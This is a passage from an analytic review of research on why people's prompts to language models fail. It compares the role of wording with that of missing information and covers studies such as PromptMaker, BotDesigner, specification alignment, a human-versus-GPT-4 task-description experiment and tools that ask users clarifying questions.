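The best evidence for the wording explanation is a pair of vocabulary prompts in the PromptMaker study, which asked for the same thing in different words and got different results. But Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive AI Alignment* that training models to follow instructions has since been one of the more effective remedies for this kind of failure. Phrasing a request for an example sentence as an instruction is very unlikely to make a current chatbot fail to write one.

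Wording may still matter in smaller ways. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Ask the AI*, a survey of prompting methods for ordinary users, that even a slight rephrasing can change a model's output. But Meincke and colleagues (2025) compared polite and commanding wordings and found almost no difference on average, which left users with no general rule to learn. The models they tested are now old, and wording may affect answers to single questions less in the models of late 2026.

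Advice about prompts usually covers much more than phrasing. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short "raw" prompts with versions rewritten using a checklist, which covered the model's role or rules, the context and the format of the answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each did two tasks each in summarising, explaining, planning and coding. The checklist prompts averaged 7.50 out of 8 and the raw prompts 5.67, so prompts still matter with recent models.

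The rewritten prompts, however, contained new information. "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a request for a seven-day trip for two adults on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. "Generate code for user input" became a request for a Python program that checks whether text is a palindrome, which reads the same backwards. No model could have inferred that task from the original request, however well it understood English. Coding also showed the largest gain, from 4.67 to 7.83. The experiment is therefore better evidence about missing information than about wording. It was small, and for each model, one person ran and scored all the tests, knowing which kind of prompt had produced each answer.

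### Treating the model like a person

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people writing prompts carry over expectations from dealing with other people, as beginners had done with PromptMaker. They watched ten people use BotDesigner, a tool for designing chatbots with prompts instead of code, to improve a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs and three had little or no programming experience, according to a *Community Perspective* profile published by Schmidt Sciences, one of the study's funders.

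Participants worked opportunistically, changing the prompt to fix a bad reply and then moving on to the next problem, often without finding out what had caused the first. All of them got the chatbot to do at least some of what they wanted, but they tended to generalize from a single success or failure. None of them used the method BotDesigner offered for testing prompts systematically.

By contrast, some of the more experienced PromptMaker users had wished for exactly this kind of testing. People may only start to want a test set after a few of their prompts have failed, and wishing for one is also easier than using one.

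Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues trace part of the problem to people's experience of instructing other people. If you show a new colleague how to do a task and they do it correctly once, you can reasonably expect them to do it again. One success is much weaker evidence with a model whose output varies from run to run. Participants also preferred to give the chatbot instructions and were reluctant to show it sample conversations, although examples often worked better with the models of the time.

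BotDesigner ran on a version of GPT-3, so these results are dated. Plain instructions work much better today, so treating the model like a person is less of a mistake than it was. Beginners can also expect the model to understand too little. Many of the students in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues thought it just looked up keywords. The habit of checking a prompt only once has probably lasted longer, because people have less reason to look for mistakes when the model is usually right.

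### Leaving out what the user wants

Terry and colleagues start from a change in what people tell a computer. In conventional software, the user chooses an operation, such as deleting a word, and the software carries it out. With a language model, the user describes an outcome and the system works out how to produce it. Their main example is the request "Write a TODO app", meaning a program that keeps a list of things to do. Their argument goes roughly like this:

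1. The request names an outcome but leaves many choices open, including the programming language, the devices the app should run on and its features.
2. Describing everything the app should do takes a fair amount of effort, so people leave things out.
3. The model cannot write an app without settling these choices in some way.
4. The user does not know beforehand how the model will settle them, and may have wanted something else.
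5. The user and the system therefore need a way to agree on the outcome that goes beyond the original request.

They call this specification alignment. The user describes the outcome, or the system infers it. The user then checks the system's interpretation against their own and corrects it until the two match well enough. For example, an assistant might reply to the TODO request that it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML, and that users will be able to add and delete items. A user who also wanted due dates can then ask for them.

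Specification alignment covers only how the system interprets the request. If an image generator paints a beautiful beach but leaves out the dog the user asked for, specification alignment is poor. If it includes the dog but paints it badly, it has understood the request but failed to carry it out.

Terry and colleagues relate this to the "gulf of execution", the design researcher Donald Norman's term for the gap between a user's goal and the input that will achieve it. In a drawing program, crossing the gulf might mean finding the right menu. With an AI system, much of the task is describing the outcome fully and correctly, and they call this part of the gulf the "specification gulf".

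The user may also have to learn what the system can do. Unlike menus and icons, an empty text box gives almost no idea of what a program is for. If someone asks for code in a new programming language that the model never saw in training, adding detail to the request will not help, and the system should tell the user that it cannot do the job. Terry and colleagues doubt that a very general system could convey everything it can and cannot do, so this part of the gulf may never close completely.

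Their paper also describes process alignment (agreeing on how the AI does the work) and evaluation alignment (helping the user check and understand the result).

The paper applies these ideas to existing tools, such as the spreadsheet add-in that translated code back into English, but contains no new experiment. Its weakest-supported claim is that better training has not solved the problem. One of the studies it cites for this, PromptMaker, used a model from before instruction training was common. The argument needs evidence that people leave out important information and that their requests fail because of it.

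### Giving the same description to a person and a model

One way to find out why requests fail is to give the same requests to a person instead of a model. If they fail mainly because models handle language badly or differ from people, the person should do much better. *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language* reports such a test.

The researchers recruited 242 people online and paired them. One person in each pair, the sender, read about a task in a long-winded story and rewrote it in simple, general terms. In one story, about comparing apartments by how late a tenant could pay the rent, the task was to find the largest number in a list. The other person, the receiver, saw only the sender's description and used it to answer four test cases. Each pair did four of twelve tasks. The researchers later gave the same descriptions to GPT-4 and several other models.

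Human receivers answered 52% of the test cases correctly. GPT-4 got 59.8% when it answered directly and 45.6% when it wrote a program to produce the answers, so people had no clear advantage over a 2023 model. The paper compares GPT-4 with a human score of 58.9%, but that figure includes the senders, who had read the original stories. Even the senders got only 66%, so some descriptions were bad because their writers had not understood the task.

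The researchers then examined a random sample of 100 descriptions. Only 45 contained everything a reader needed, and 33 contained none of it. In one description, the sender used the names "Small" and "Big" without explaining that they stood for the numbers of one-dollar and five-dollar bills. GPT-4 did well when the information was there:

| Information in the description | GPT-4 answering directly | GPT-4 writing code |
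|---|---|---|
| Everything needed | 3.24 out of 4 | 3.47 out of 4 |
| Nothing needed | 1.85 out of 4 | 1.27 out of 4 |

In a follow-up, 95 people wrote descriptions for GPT-4 itself. The tasks were harder and closer to daily life, such as working out a bill with special offers, and the researchers presented them mostly as pictures. Only 22 of 100 sampled descriptions were complete. GPT-4 did badly even with those, averaging 1.6 out of 4 when it answered directly and 0.7 when it wrote code. A current model would probably do far better on the 22 complete descriptions, but the other 78 would still be incomplete.

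Programming experience helped only modestly. When programmers wrote the descriptions, human receivers got an average of 0.43 more test cases right out of four. In the follow-up, GPT-4 got 0.38 more right when it answered directly and 0.29 more when it wrote code. The gap would probably be larger if success depended mainly on sounding like a programmer.

The researchers also asked some senders to add their own test cases, each with an input and the right answer. In the follow-up, this raised GPT-4's score by 0.42 out of 4 when it wrote code, but made no difference when it answered directly. For human receivers, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. A third of the senders asked for test cases sent none. Test cases can also mislead, and half of the time, non-programmers in the follow-up included at least one that was wrong.

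This is the strongest evidence for the missing-information explanation, but the experiment differs from ordinary prompting in two ways. Participants described somebody else's task, which they could misunderstand, whereas a person who wants a TODO app describes their own. The human receivers were also strangers, and a colleague who knew the project might have filled in many of the gaps.

### Whether a better model could guess

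A capable model can often fill in the gaps by itself. Nearly everybody who wants a TODO app wants to add and delete items, so a model that includes both without being told saves the user some typing. The researchers who ran the person-or-model experiment expect better models to guess better, but they also expect people to keep writing incomplete descriptions.

GPT-4 averaged 1.85 out of 4 on descriptions with no useful information, but that score may overstate how well the model can guess. Four of the twelve tasks had only two possible answers, such as true or false, so some of the points may have been luck.

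Guessing also has a limit that does not depend on the model's ability. Two people can type "Write a TODO app" and want different apps, and a model given only that prompt cannot tell which app each person wants. Earlier conversations or files on the user's computer might provide the missing information, but the user has to have supplied it at some point.

Users may not have clear preferences when they start, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, so the model may have nothing definite to guess. The paper's prototype turns phrases in a prompt, such as "funny" or "3 paragraphs", into sliders and other controls that the user can adjust after seeing a draft. Twelve people tried it, and it helped them reach target preferences more precisely than text prompts alone. Because the participants were working towards targets, the study is better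 evidence that controls help people express preferences than that they help people discover them.

Terry and colleagues accept that a quick first attempt may be more useful than a long discussion for a user who has not decided what they want. They think work can start before people and AI systems agree on everything, because correcting a piece of code can be faster than specifying it. But if an action is costly, unsafe or impossible to undo, they think the user should be able to check how the system has interpreted the request before it acts.

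### Whether it could ask

A model can also request missing information, but this helped surprisingly little in the person-or-model experiment. Some of the human receivers could question their sender in a chat window. In the follow-up, GPT-4 could comment once on each description, and the sender could then revise it. Neither method had a statistically significant effect on the number of correct answers, although the gain from GPT-4's comments, 0.2 out of 4, was close to significant when GPT-4 answered directly.

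Part of the trouble was the quality of GPT-4's questions. It once asked whether a client would have to pay for a free smoothie, and it gave one sender eight points to deal with. Users also have to reply, and non-programmers, who most needed the help, did so less often. They responded to GPT-4's comments on 70% of the descriptions that received any, compared with 98% for programmers.

Newer models may ask better questions. In Ghosh's comparison, letting the model ask up to three questions raised the average score from 5.67 to 6.67, still below the 7.50 for checklist prompts. Claude did about as well with questions (7.38) as with a checklist (7.25), while Grok's score barely rose, from 5.38 with the raw prompt to 5.50 with questions. Each single-model average comes from only eight answers.

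In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues tested a much longer set of questions. Twelve people from a university community built two small websites, an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures and a guide to alien planets, using a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For one website they typed whatever they liked into a chat box. For the other they answered questions about how people would use the site, its tone, its main interactions, what should stand out and what to avoid, and the software turned their answers into a prompt.

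With the questions, participants typed about 24 fewer words when revising their prompts, but took almost 16 minutes longer. They gave the two results almost identical ratings for matching their intentions. Eight of the twelve participants still preferred the questions, and ten said the questions made them think harder about what they wanted. One participant said the method was good at "forcing me to understand what my product would look like".

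Participants may not have had strong intentions for a website about fantasy creatures, so the matching scores are hard to interpret. They were also fairly familiar with AI tools. Agarwal and colleagues call the study exploratory. Several participants complained that the questions were repetitive, and a quicker set might work better.

A system can let people build up and test a list of requirements instead of asking everything at the start. Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues, including Terry, took this approach in *Gensors* (2025), which lets people describe what they want a camera to watch for. A parent might want an alert when a toddler is getting into mischief, but families differ on what counts as mischief. The user and the system break the request into separate criteria. A fast Gemini model checks the camera image against each criterion, and a slower, more capable one combines the answers into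 a verdict. If the alert goes off at the wrong moment, the user can see which criterion was responsible. The system also suggests criteria and situations to test.

The study's twelve participants reported feeling more in control and finding it easier to communicate what they wanted. The suggestions also included criteria they had overlooked. These results fit the idea that people leave out things they care about, but the evidence is largely what a few people told the team that built the tool. It is also hard to know whether a suggestion reminded a participant of something they already wanted or gave them a new idea.
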